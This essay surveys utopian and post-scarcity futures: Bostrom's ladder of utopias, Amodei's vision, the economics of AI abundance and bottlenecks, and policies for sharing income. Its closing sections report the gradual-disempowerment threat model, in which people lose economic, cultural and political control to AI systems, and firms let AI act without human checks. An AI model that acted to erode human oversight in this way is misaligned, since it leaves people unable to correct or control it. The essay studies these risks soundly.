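# Would a solved world be good? Utopian and post-scarcity futures as a goal for humanity

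## What a solved world is and why people argue about it

A solved world is one in which technology and good government have removed people's practical problems: hunger, disease, drudgery, and eventually the need to do anything in particular to get by. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). Ten years earlier, Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about how artificial intelligence might end in disaster. In *Deep Utopia*, he supposes instead that people safely build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain), govern it well and put the resulting wealth to good use. He asks what anyone would then live for.

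People have long dreamed of plenty. Medieval peasants imagined the Land of Cockaigne, where the sky rained cheese and the walls were sausages, as Anthony Cuthbertson recounts in *AI and the meaning of life*, an article for The Independent. People with a full refrigerator and a delivery app can now get food almost that easily, but few of them think they live in paradise. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the host Spencer Greenberg told a story, which he was not certain was true, about a tribe whose afterlife was just like normal life except that the cows gave more milk. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife would dream of sweeter fruit, then of softer beds, and that anyone who kept imagining improvements would eventually arrive at a solved world.

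Bostrom finds that as improvements to the world accumulate, the result stops looking attractive, even though each one looks like a plain gain. The present world without childhood leukaemia, for example, is just better. He compares this to cosmetic surgery, where removing a wart helps but carrying on indefinitely does not. Much of the argument about solved worlds is over whether something valuable is lost along the way or the end point only seems bad because it is so unfamiliar.

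### The ladder of utopias

Bostrom sorts utopias by how deeply they change the human condition, and Daniel S. Smith's review, *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, lists five kinds, from the least change to the most. Keeping fit is a good activity to compare across the five, because it is ordinary and people do it for several reasons at once. For example, a woman of fifty might run three mornings a week, mainly for her heart.

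On the lowest rung, only government and culture have improved, according to the values of whoever is imagining the utopia. Smith mentions feminist and Marxist versions. The blogger Scott Alexander calls utopias of this sort "shallow" in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Scarcity and sickness persist, but the state shares goods out fairly and everyone gets good medical care. Our runner still gets up at six, but she has a safe park, a shorter working day and a doctor she can afford.

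The next level is post-scarcity, where everyone can get ordinary material goods at almost no cost. The runner can easily get running shoes, a treadmill and a good diet. In Smith's account, people at this level still have to work to put these resources to use, so she still fits her runs around a job.

In a post-work world no one needs a job, either to live or to keep the economy running. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast something close to this nearly a century ago, when he predicted a 15-hour work week. Someone who wants to get fit in a post-work world has all day to train. She has the same reason to train as before, because exercise is still the only way to get fit.

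That reason disappears on the fourth rung, the post-instrumental world, where no practical purpose, including self-improvement, requires human effort. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives Bostrom's example of nanobots, microscopic robots that condition the body during sleep. They do this better than running did, so she can still run if she likes, but she no longer needs to for her health. Bostrom calls this loss of the need for any useful effort "deep redundancy" and considers the loss of paid work shallow by comparison.

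She might reply that she runs because she loves it. The top rung challenges that answer too, because in a plastic world people can redesign their bodies, minds and desires at will, or, as Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* puts it, "with a mere thought, or by taking a pill". She can change her legs, whether she enjoys running, and whether she wants to run at all. If she still loves running, she has chosen not to change that, and it is fair to ask why.

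The largest gap on this ladder is between the post-work and the post-instrumental world. The difficulties up to the post-work world are mostly political and economic, and people have some experience of them, because there have always been people who were retired or rich enough not to work. But nobody has lived in a world where effort was pointless even as a means of improving oneself.

The top two rungs belong to what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that are physically possible to develop. *New Book Summary*, from the site To Summarise, notes that some limits would remain, partly physical and partly arising from what people value. Status, for instance, would stay scarce however rich everyone became. Technological maturity does not strictly require AI. Bostrom told Greenberg that, given unlimited time, people could in principle get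 most of the way by writing a separate conventional program for every task in the economy, but he thinks it far easier to build one AI that can learn them all. He guesses that, if things go well, a solved world might follow "perhaps not long after" machines overtake human intelligence.

Discussions of the nearer future often use a weaker term, transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That could happen without anyone getting past the second or third rung, so a person can expect transformative AI within a decade and still think the plastic world is a fantasy.

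### Three questions

Critics and defenders of solved worlds often talk past each other because some are asking whether such a world would be good for its inhabitants, others whether it would be good overall, and others whether it is wise to aim for it.

Bostrom spends most of *Deep Utopia* on whether the inhabitants, the runner and people like her, would have lives worth wanting, which is not quite the same as whether they would feel content. Alexander points out in the Astral Codex Ten review that a technologically mature society could guarantee the feelings by supplying bliss and a sense of profound meaning directly to the brain. People worry that the inhabitants might feel fulfilled and be mistaken.

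A world can suit the humans living comfortably in it and still be a poor one overall, because an overall verdict also has to count animals and any digital minds (AI systems that are conscious, or that matter morally for some other reason). On many views it also has to count people who could have existed and never did, and whatever else of value a civilisation with those resources might have produced. The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of this argument in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*. If the future contains creatures vastly more capable than us, Hanson would rather know what they would do with it than how someone like Bostrom would pass the time there. He also thinks it quite unlikely that beings like us would stay rich, peaceful and in charge for long. In the Arena Magazine review, Ginevra Davis expects that a plastic utopia would mostly house post-evolutionary and non-biological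 minds, and finds it odd that Bostrom leaves them out. Bostrom would presumably reply that he left them out on purpose. In the Clearer Thinking interview he says that the future should go well for animals and digital minds too, and lists the ethics of digital minds among three problems that the book sets aside. The other two are alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and governance, the political problem of getting people to use them well.

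Whether to aim at a solved world depends on the odds of success and on the harm the attempt could do. The worst harm would be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the future's possible value. Extinction is easy to recognise, but Bostrom admits that the rest of the category is hard to apply to AI, since a radically transformed world lies somewhere on a spectrum of value. He also sees no reason to insist that humans must go on in exactly their present form for millions of years. Deciding what counts as a catastrophe therefore already involves judging whether a solved world would be good.

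Pursuing a solved world could do damage even if the result were splendid. Smith thinks the most dangerous thing about Bostrom's vision is that people might adopt it as a religion, because someone who is certain of paradise can justify anything on the way there. This objection applies to the pursuit and has no bearing on whether people would enjoy living in a solved world. Such worries are part of why some writers prefer to aim for something short of utopia, such as the halfway state that the philosopher William MacAskill calls "viatopia". Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect the very long-run outcome for civilisation. Bostrom's own organisation has been named after this field since the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, closed in April 2024.

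### From philosophy seminar to company essay

Until recently this was a topic for philosophers and science fiction writers, but the heads of AI companies now write about it too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what the world might look like five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

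Amodei argued that AI would bring change in five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He expected it to help cure most diseases, lengthen life, treat mental illness, speed up growth in poor countries and strengthen democratic institutions. His most specific prediction, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years' progress in 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". He also set limits on the pace of progress. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood endorsed, Amodei was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

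Amodei's essay opens with four reasons against writing about the benefits of AI. First, market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, but people's actions can greatly change the risks, so effort is better spent there. Second, AI companies that dwell on the benefits sound like propagandists. Third, he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms. Fourth, a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, brings in unexamined assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought fear was "one kind of motivator, but it's not enough", and that people also needed something to fight for.

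These are good reasons, and they are mostly about whether to aim at a utopia or to advertise one. The claim about market forces is shakier than the others, because Amodei himself says that narrowing global inequality, one of his five hopes, would take deliberate effort. He also heads a company that sells AI, a conflict of interest which he raises himself. His later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is much darker. In it he calls the 2024 vision a dream of a civilisation that had "made it through to adulthood", and says it is deeply unclear whether existing institutions are mature enough to handle the coming power.

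Nearly everything Amodei promises would fit on the lower three rungs of Bostrom's ladder. Most of it is getting rid of bad things, and few people dispute that curing diseases is good. Bostrom agrees, and says that removing the bad things might be reason enough to want a solved world even if it offered nothing else. He then sets this aside, because his problem arises once everything on Amodei's list has been achieved.

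AI at the end of 2026 meets parts of Amodei's definition and misses others. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture of computer science, which held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) reported that two models with thousands of dollars for experiments failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

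AI laboratories are now also discussing what people would do with themselves. In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen went to Google DeepMind in London to talk about the meaning of life after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any mental task), and said he had never spoken to so many philosophers there. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees a continuum and doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. If he is right, people will face the problem of purpose gradually, as one activity after another no longer requires them.

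### Why study so remote a case

An AI that writes software is still a long way from nanobots that exercise people in their sleep, but Bostrom gives two reasons to think about the nanobots now.

One is that choices about the far future may come soon. He writes that civilisation seems to be nearing "a critical juncture" at which people will have to decide what kind of future they want, and that they should prepare for it. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said that some group, perhaps in an AI laboratory, a government or a deliberation involving all of humanity, may one day have to decide, and he would like it to have something to read first. He worries that the decision could otherwise depend on a stock phrase or on somebody's mood that day.

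An obvious objection is that we should leave the question of a solved world to better minds, and Bostrom's own view of philosophy supports it. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that he has long thought of philosophy as having a deadline. Superintelligent machines or cognitively enhanced people will eventually do it much better, so present-day philosophers should stick to questions where it matters to have the answer now. Waiting would be sensible if nothing irreversible happened in the meantime, so the case for starting early depends on the fear that people will settle the matter first, by decision or by drift.

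The other reason would hold even if a solved world never came. Bostrom, quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, describes the idea as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions break our values into their elementary parts. The runner shows how this is supposed to work. Her health, her enjoyment and her pride in the effort all come from the same run, so she cannot easily tell how much she cares about each. If a pill gave her the health alone and she still hesitated to give up running, then health was not all she wanted. If the pill gave her the enjoyment as well, any remaining reluctance would have to be about something else.

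Hanson complains in Overcoming Bias that Bostrom's questions suit people much like Bostrom, academics in rich Western societies. Somebody from an older civilisation might have asked about honour or about having countless descendants, and Bostrom says little about either. So the thought experiment may reveal only what one kind of person values at one moment in history. That is a serious limitation if the results are meant to guide a decision on behalf of everyone, but less serious for a reader who only wants to find out what she cares about.

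Hammerton complains instead that Bostrom "never circles back to" his two reasons, both of which Hammerton calls excellent. The book has hundreds of pages on life in a post-instrumental world but little on how any of these discussions would help with the coming choices, or on what we have learned from the accelerator. It also lacks a normal conclusion; in the story that frames the book, a university dean cuts off the last lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. Hammerton fears that many readers will finish the book unpersuaded that deep redundancy deserved so much attention. Bostrom has said that he meant it more as an experience than as an argument for a thesis, which explains the missing conclusion but leaves readers to work out what follows from the book.

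## How AI could produce abundance and what would stay scarce

Bostrom mostly takes abundance as given and asks what people would do with it. Whether it will come at all is a question for economists, and a good place to start is Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which forecast the 15-hour week. Keynes wrote it as the Great Depression was setting in, when many people thought progress was over. He disagreed, partly because he had great faith in compound interest. He calculated that £40,000 of the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain, invested at 3¼% a year, would have grown by 1930 to about £4 billion, the value of all Britain's foreign investments.

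Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. If there were no important wars and the population did not grow much, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. He doubted that people would enjoy this at first, because evolution had fitted them for the struggle, and most of the rich of his day, who had escaped it early, had used their leisure badly. He feared a general "nervous breakdown". The 15-hour week was meant to put that problem off by sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, since most people would need some work to be contented.

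### Why people still work more than 15 hours

Keynes was right about growth. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, reports that by 2011 real GDP per person in the United Kingdom was a little over five times its 1931 level, despite a world war and slower growth than in most other advanced economies. Men's working hours fell only from about 2,500 a year to 1,840, whereas Keynes's 15-hour week would come to 780. Very roughly, a man in 2011 worked 35 hours a week but earned the average income of 1931 in the first seven.

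Keynes's essay contains part of the explanation. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. A person can get enough food, which is an absolute need, but relative needs may be insatiable because the standard rises with everyone's income. Keynes expected people to lose interest in earning once they had met their absolute needs, but he seems to have underestimated how much they would go on spending to keep up with each other.

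The two kinds of need are also harder to separate than he suggested. A car was a luxury in 1931, but once shops and employers have moved to places that people reach by car, a family needs one to shop and get to work, whether or not it cares about status. Crafts lists other explanations from economists, including new goods, advertising, and the fact that a higher wage makes time off easier to afford but also increases the pay lost by taking it.

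Crafts adds that people took much of their free time in retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Men's lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted from 1930s life expectancy forecasts. Some of those hours went to housework, so leisure alone rose by only 42%. The need to pay for long retirements also gave people a reason to keep working long weeks. These figures cover only men, and Keynes was also writing about men's work.

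### A ceiling or no ceiling

The growth that Keynes foresaw came mostly from better machines with people still working alongside them. A solved world requires output to keep rising even when people contribute nothing. Economists often describe the difference with a formula for output:

Y = (a·A^r + (1−a)·H^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, A is the input from AI, H is the input from humans, and a is the weight on AI's input. The exponent r, which is at most 1, measures how easily AI can replace people. Suppose a is 0.5, H stays at 1, and A grows from 1. Output then also starts at 1.

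If r = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5). As A grows, 0.5/A shrinks towards zero and output rises towards 1/0.5 = 2. If r = 1, the formula becomes Y = 0.5A + 0.5, and output grows for as long as A does.

| AI input (A) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 500,000.5 |

The r = −1 economy resembles a court where AI drafts every document in a second but human judges must still hear every case. Faster drafting helps a bit, but then the number of judges limits how many cases the court can finish. Adding judges raises that ceiling without removing it, just as doubling H doubles the economy's ceiling to 4. The r = 1 economy resembles a court where AI can hear cases too.

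Output has a ceiling whenever r is below zero. At the threshold, r = 0, it grows without limit, but slowly, with the square root of A. Unlimited abundance therefore depends on whether any essential task still needs a person.

AI itself could move an economy across that line. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies the same formula to the economy's thinking work. In the paper, a negative r represents a world where people use AI as a tool, and a positive r represents the world after transformative AI, when the human contribution is replaceable. So a low r today doesn't mean that r will stay low.

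### The last human tasks

Economists call a task that holds back everything else a weak link, or a bottleneck. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet workers are not 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has grown at about 2% a year throughout that period. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a human still has to decide which matrix to invert.

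Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If machines did all of that work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only about 2% when r = −1. If AI took over all the cognitive work that people do, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by half when r = −1, and by less than a fifth at their preferred value of about −2.3. The calculation assumes that workers don't move to other tasks. In practice, people who lost cognitive jobs could move to the tasks that remained, and output would rise further.

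They also simulate the coming decades, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A model that predicts infinite income has left out some physical limit. The two simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve, and neither produces explosive growth until the last weak links are gone.

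The historical half of the paper is better supported, but it relies on uncertain data about automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. To find out which tasks firms automated and when, they used ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". When they halve the automation rate it reported, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

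While weak links remain, they also grow more expensive. A haircut takes a barber about as long today as it did in 1931, but barbers must earn enough to keep them from leaving for trades where machines have raised pay, so haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. As a result, the sectors that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of spending. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Yet Americans eat more now than they did then. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy in which people must always do 5% of tasks eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at half a percent a year.

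Many people in AI expect much faster change than this. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

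*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) makes the best theoretical case for the optimists. It assumes that machines can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it was profitable to use machines instead. Machines therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work, even if people keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows in step with computing power, as in the r = 1 column, though without exploding to infinity.

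Restrepo's conclusion depends heavily on his first assumption, and others have looked for tasks that violate it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps his framework but supposes that some essential physical task is impossible to automate. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills any toddler has, like grasping and walking, have been harder to automate than chess.) Human labour then remains necessary however much computing power there is. This no longer holds if automating the task is possible but takes a very large amount of computing power, because the supply will eventually grow large enough.

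*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last bottleneck would instead be checking the machines' work. Even if AI did 99% of all work, the 1% that was essential human oversight would hold back the rest. People might choose to keep this bottleneck, since removing it would mean relying on work that no person has checked.

The record so far supports the weak-link view. The economist Phil Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for computers and electronics, only about half of the value across the whole supply chain goes to machines and other capital. But no machine so far has been able to do everything, so this record is weak evidence about machines that can.

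### What stays scarce

Even if machines take over the last essential task, output cannot grow without limit, because AI needs hardware, and hardware needs energy and matter. Growiec and colleagues expect computer hardware and robots to become the new bottleneck once human thinking stops being one. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10^21 operations a second and that the figure could in the long run reach 10^54. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about 110 years. After that, each person's share of computing power would depend on how many people, or digital minds, there were.

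Land is a more familiar example of scarcity. A man who tried to live on seven hours' pay a week in 2011 would have struggled to pay rent, because his neighbours were also five times richer than their grandparents and were bidding for the same homes. Robots could build upwards or out at sea, and virtual landscapes might satisfy many people. But robots could not build a second old town of Venice, or fit more than a few houses next door to someone's sister.

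Some goods are inherently scarce. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods because their value to one person depends on others having less of them. He compared competing for them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd where everyone else does the same, so nobody sees any better. The runner on Bostrom's ladder can have any shoes she likes in a post-scarcity world, but only one woman can win her age group. Top jobs, first editions and invitations to small parties are also positional goods. They meet what Keynes called relative needs, which growth cannot satisfy for everyone at once.

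People may want such things even when no one is watching. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people bid roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, would have no chance to get it. The bidders were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it gave them no information about the product's quality. If Imas is right that people like having what others want and cannot have, people would still have something to compete over in a society that met every material need, and they might compete harder.

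The supply of human attention is also fixed. If AI let everyone make films, each film-maker would get, on average, only as many hours of viewing as one person can give. An AI could watch every film and respond warmly, but that would not satisfy someone who wants to be seen by other people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists attention among the things that would stay scarce, along with energy, land, minerals, positional goods, care, legitimacy and trusted institutions.

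Finally, people value some services because a person provides them. *What will remain for people to do* gives this preference as one of three reasons why some paid work would survive. The others are that it could still be efficient to leave people the tasks at which they are least outclassed, and that there may be moral reasons for a human to do some tasks. Imas's example of this preference is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and hired more baristas. He expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, as people grow richer. Cost disease would add to the shift.

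Trammell is doubtful. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that, with enough automation, people would have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Restrepo doubts that the taste for a human touch would last if the alternative were much better, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because they preferred a human doctor. Nobody has the data to settle this, and Imas himself says economists do not know how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved. The answer matters a great deal for wages and for labour's share of income, but less for abundance, since people could still have coffee if human baristas were scarce.

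"Post-scarcity" is therefore a fair name for a world in which ordinary material goods cost almost nothing, but it is misleading if it suggests that people would no longer have to choose, bid or go without. Since cheap goods would take up little of their budgets, people would probably spend most of their money on whatever was still scarce, such as homes with a sea view, and might complain about prices as much as they do now. But they would be able to afford food, which would be nearly all the improvement that matters for anyone who is hungry today.

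### How far off abundance is in 2026

If AI were already removing the main bottlenecks, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. In September 2026, however, Growiec and colleagues judged AI's economic effects disappointing so far, except in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They point out that firms take years to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it, and that productivity often dips before it rises, so a slow start does not rule out larger effects later.

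In August 2026 Conversable Economist put American growth over the half-century since 1970 at about 2% a year. At that rate, output doubles in 35 years and rises eightfold in about 105. Eightfold is the top of the range Keynes predicted in 1930 for the rise in living standards.

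## Who would own and control an abundant world

Output can grow fiftyfold without making most people any richer. In the economy with r = 1, where AI can both draft court documents and hear cases, multiplying the original AI input by a hundred raises output from 1 to 50.5. If employers pay people what their work adds to output, all the humans together still earn 0.5, as they did at the start, and their share of income falls from half to about 1%. In the economy with r = −1, where a human judge must hear every case, the same increase in AI input almost doubles output, to 1.98. But people earn 1.96 of that, nearly four times as much as before, because their work limits how much can be produced.

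In this example, then, workers do better in the economy that stays poor. The contrast is milder if AI is a good but imperfect replacement for people. With r = 0.5, human earnings would rise more than fivefold even as their share fell to 9%. Most of the gains would still go to the AI's owners, but if everyone owned an equal part of it, everyone would be rich.

### The shares of income under full automation

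Growiec and colleagues include ownership in a formula of this kind. The inputs to their model are human thinking, AI software, and physical capital, which includes computer chips, robots, and ordinary machines and buildings. Every machine needs instructions from a person or AI, so extra machines are of little use without extra thinking. They assume that AI improves faster than people do, that the owners of each input earn roughly what it contributes, and that without new policies people's holdings stay as unequal as they are now.

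As long as some essential tasks need a person, labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run, even if AI companies do very well for a while. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero. The share that goes to AI software does too, because a company can copy a program onto every chip it has, which makes software plentiful while chips and robots are scarce. Capital's share rises towards 100%, and that income would go to the owners of data centres and robots.

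The result about software is less secure than the one about wages. It requires software to keep outgrowing hardware, but the paper also assumes that hardware and total thinking power grow at the same rate in the long run. Software would then keep a constant share under the paper's own formula.

The shift from wages to capital matters because people own capital very unequally. Everyone has one brain, but a family can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to its children. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

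In the United States labour's share is already at a record low, though far from zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a different Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Neither figure shows that AI is responsible. In the businesses that the Bureau covers, people worked slightly more hours than a year earlier. Their average hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.4%, so their share fell.

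### Ways to share the income

Suppose ten people live in an automated economy that produces 100 units a year, and one of them owns all the machines. The government could tax half the owner's income and pay it out equally as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The owner would end up with 55 units and each of the others with 5. Or the government could give everyone an equal claim on half the machines, known as universal basic capital (UBC). The incomes would again be 55 and 5.

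If output doubles, the nine automatically get 10 each under UBC. Under UBI they get 10 only if the government has tied the payment to capital income. If it fixed the payment at 5, they still get 5 each and the owner gets 155.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that these two policies are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently, provided that taxes on capital pay for the UBI and the payment grows with capital income. They see an advantage in UBC because owners taxed to fund a UBI still hold the machines and have good reason to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than profits. But UBC works only if people cannot sell their holdings, since otherwise the rich could buy them up. The paper also compares several other policies, assuming in each case that the government pays out the proceeds as UBI.

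| Policy under full automation | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls | Fails if people can sell their claims |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls | Owners can evade it or move abroad |
| Tradable permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls | Needs close monitoring |
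| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Falls, less reliably | Natural resources earn under 5% of income today |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Falls, less reliably | Misses resources that AI uses for its own purposes |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged | Software's share of income shrinks to nothing |

A tax on AI software looks attractive now because a handful of companies own the leading models, and according to the paper it could help in the short run. The tax scores poorly in the long run, but that score depends on the uncertain result about software, so the tax may deserve a better one.

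No country has yet adopted a permanent UBI, and a national scheme would do little for a country whose machines belong to foreigners. In the model, sending profits abroad reduces inequality at home, but only because it makes the country poorer. The government of a country without data centres could still charge foreign companies based on their sales there, as one proposal for UBC suggests. Even so, the gaps between countries might grow enormous, even if each country shared its own income fairly.

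### Losing influence without a revolt

All these policies need a government that wants to adopt and keep them. Governments and employers have treated ordinary people well partly because they needed them. Workers could stop production by striking, wages supplied much of the tax revenue, and armies needed soldiers who were willing to fight. If machines did the producing and the fighting, and their owners paid the taxes, people might still have the vote, but they would have little to bargain with if someone ignored the result. Their welfare would then depend on the goodwill of the owners, the state or the AI systems themselves.

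In January 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society this way even if no AI ever rebelled. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), they expect this to happen in three areas at once. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, large amounts of AI-made content would change what people believe and want. In politics, AI would run an efficient bureaucracy that gives citizens no real way to take part.

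All of this can happen without anyone intending it. A company whose managers insist on understanding every decision loses business to one that lets its AI act without that check, and ministers may no longer be able to understand the laws their ministry drafts with AI. Losses in one area also make losses in the others harder to resist. For instance, people without an income of their own cannot easily fund a newspaper or a political campaign.

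Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes things worse and the public offers no serious resistance. He expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict, well before machines were able to run everything. There are signs that he is right about the public mood. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites a poll in which Americans appeared more hostile to building data centres than nuclear power plants, and an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom were worried that people would lose their jobs to AI.

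Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it might lead to a crackdown as easily as to better laws. It is also likely to work best early, while people can still withhold their labour. Once they had lost that bargaining power, they would find it much harder to get back.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that depend little on their citizens' work. A ruler who sells oil can pay the army without taxing anyone, and gains little from building schools. Many such countries do poorly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Some writers on AI expect a similar "intelligence curse" when AI becomes the main source of income.

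But oil states differ a great deal. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle took the money.

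Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers share oil wealth because they fear revolt. Oman's rulers faced a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win the population over. Norway shares its oil wealth for a different reason, which is that it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its national oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

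So a government that does not need its people's work may still look after them. But Oman's route depends on a credible threat of revolt, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that threat. Rulers of oil states still need human soldiers and officials, who have families and can change sides. Norway's route is more promising for countries that already have strong institutions, provided they decide who gets the income before it becomes enormous.

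Generosity would also be much cheaper than it is for an oil state. If output per person were fifty times today's, a government could give everyone today's average income for 2% of total output. Even a rather selfish elite might pay that to avoid trouble or feel good about itself. However, people would be bidding against data centres for land and energy, so the same income might buy less of what they needed. A government can also withdraw what it gives. Several Gulf monarchies have been adding taxes and cutting subsidies that their citizens relied on for generations.

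### Ownership, law and loyal AI

People who owned the machines might not need anyone's generosity. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic of Kulveit's paper points out that the end of wages does not by itself transfer anything to AI. Humans own the capital by default, and an AI adviser could invest the proceeds for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critic expects a few humans to end up with economic power and doubts that humanity as a whole would lose it.

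In the discussion below the piece, Kulveit replied that ordinary investors may struggle to hold a fair share of a radically changing economy, and that property rights are only as good as the state that enforces them. Another participant added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Kulveit also doubted that owning something on paper means controlling it, and gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the name of the king although he has very little say in how the government spends it.

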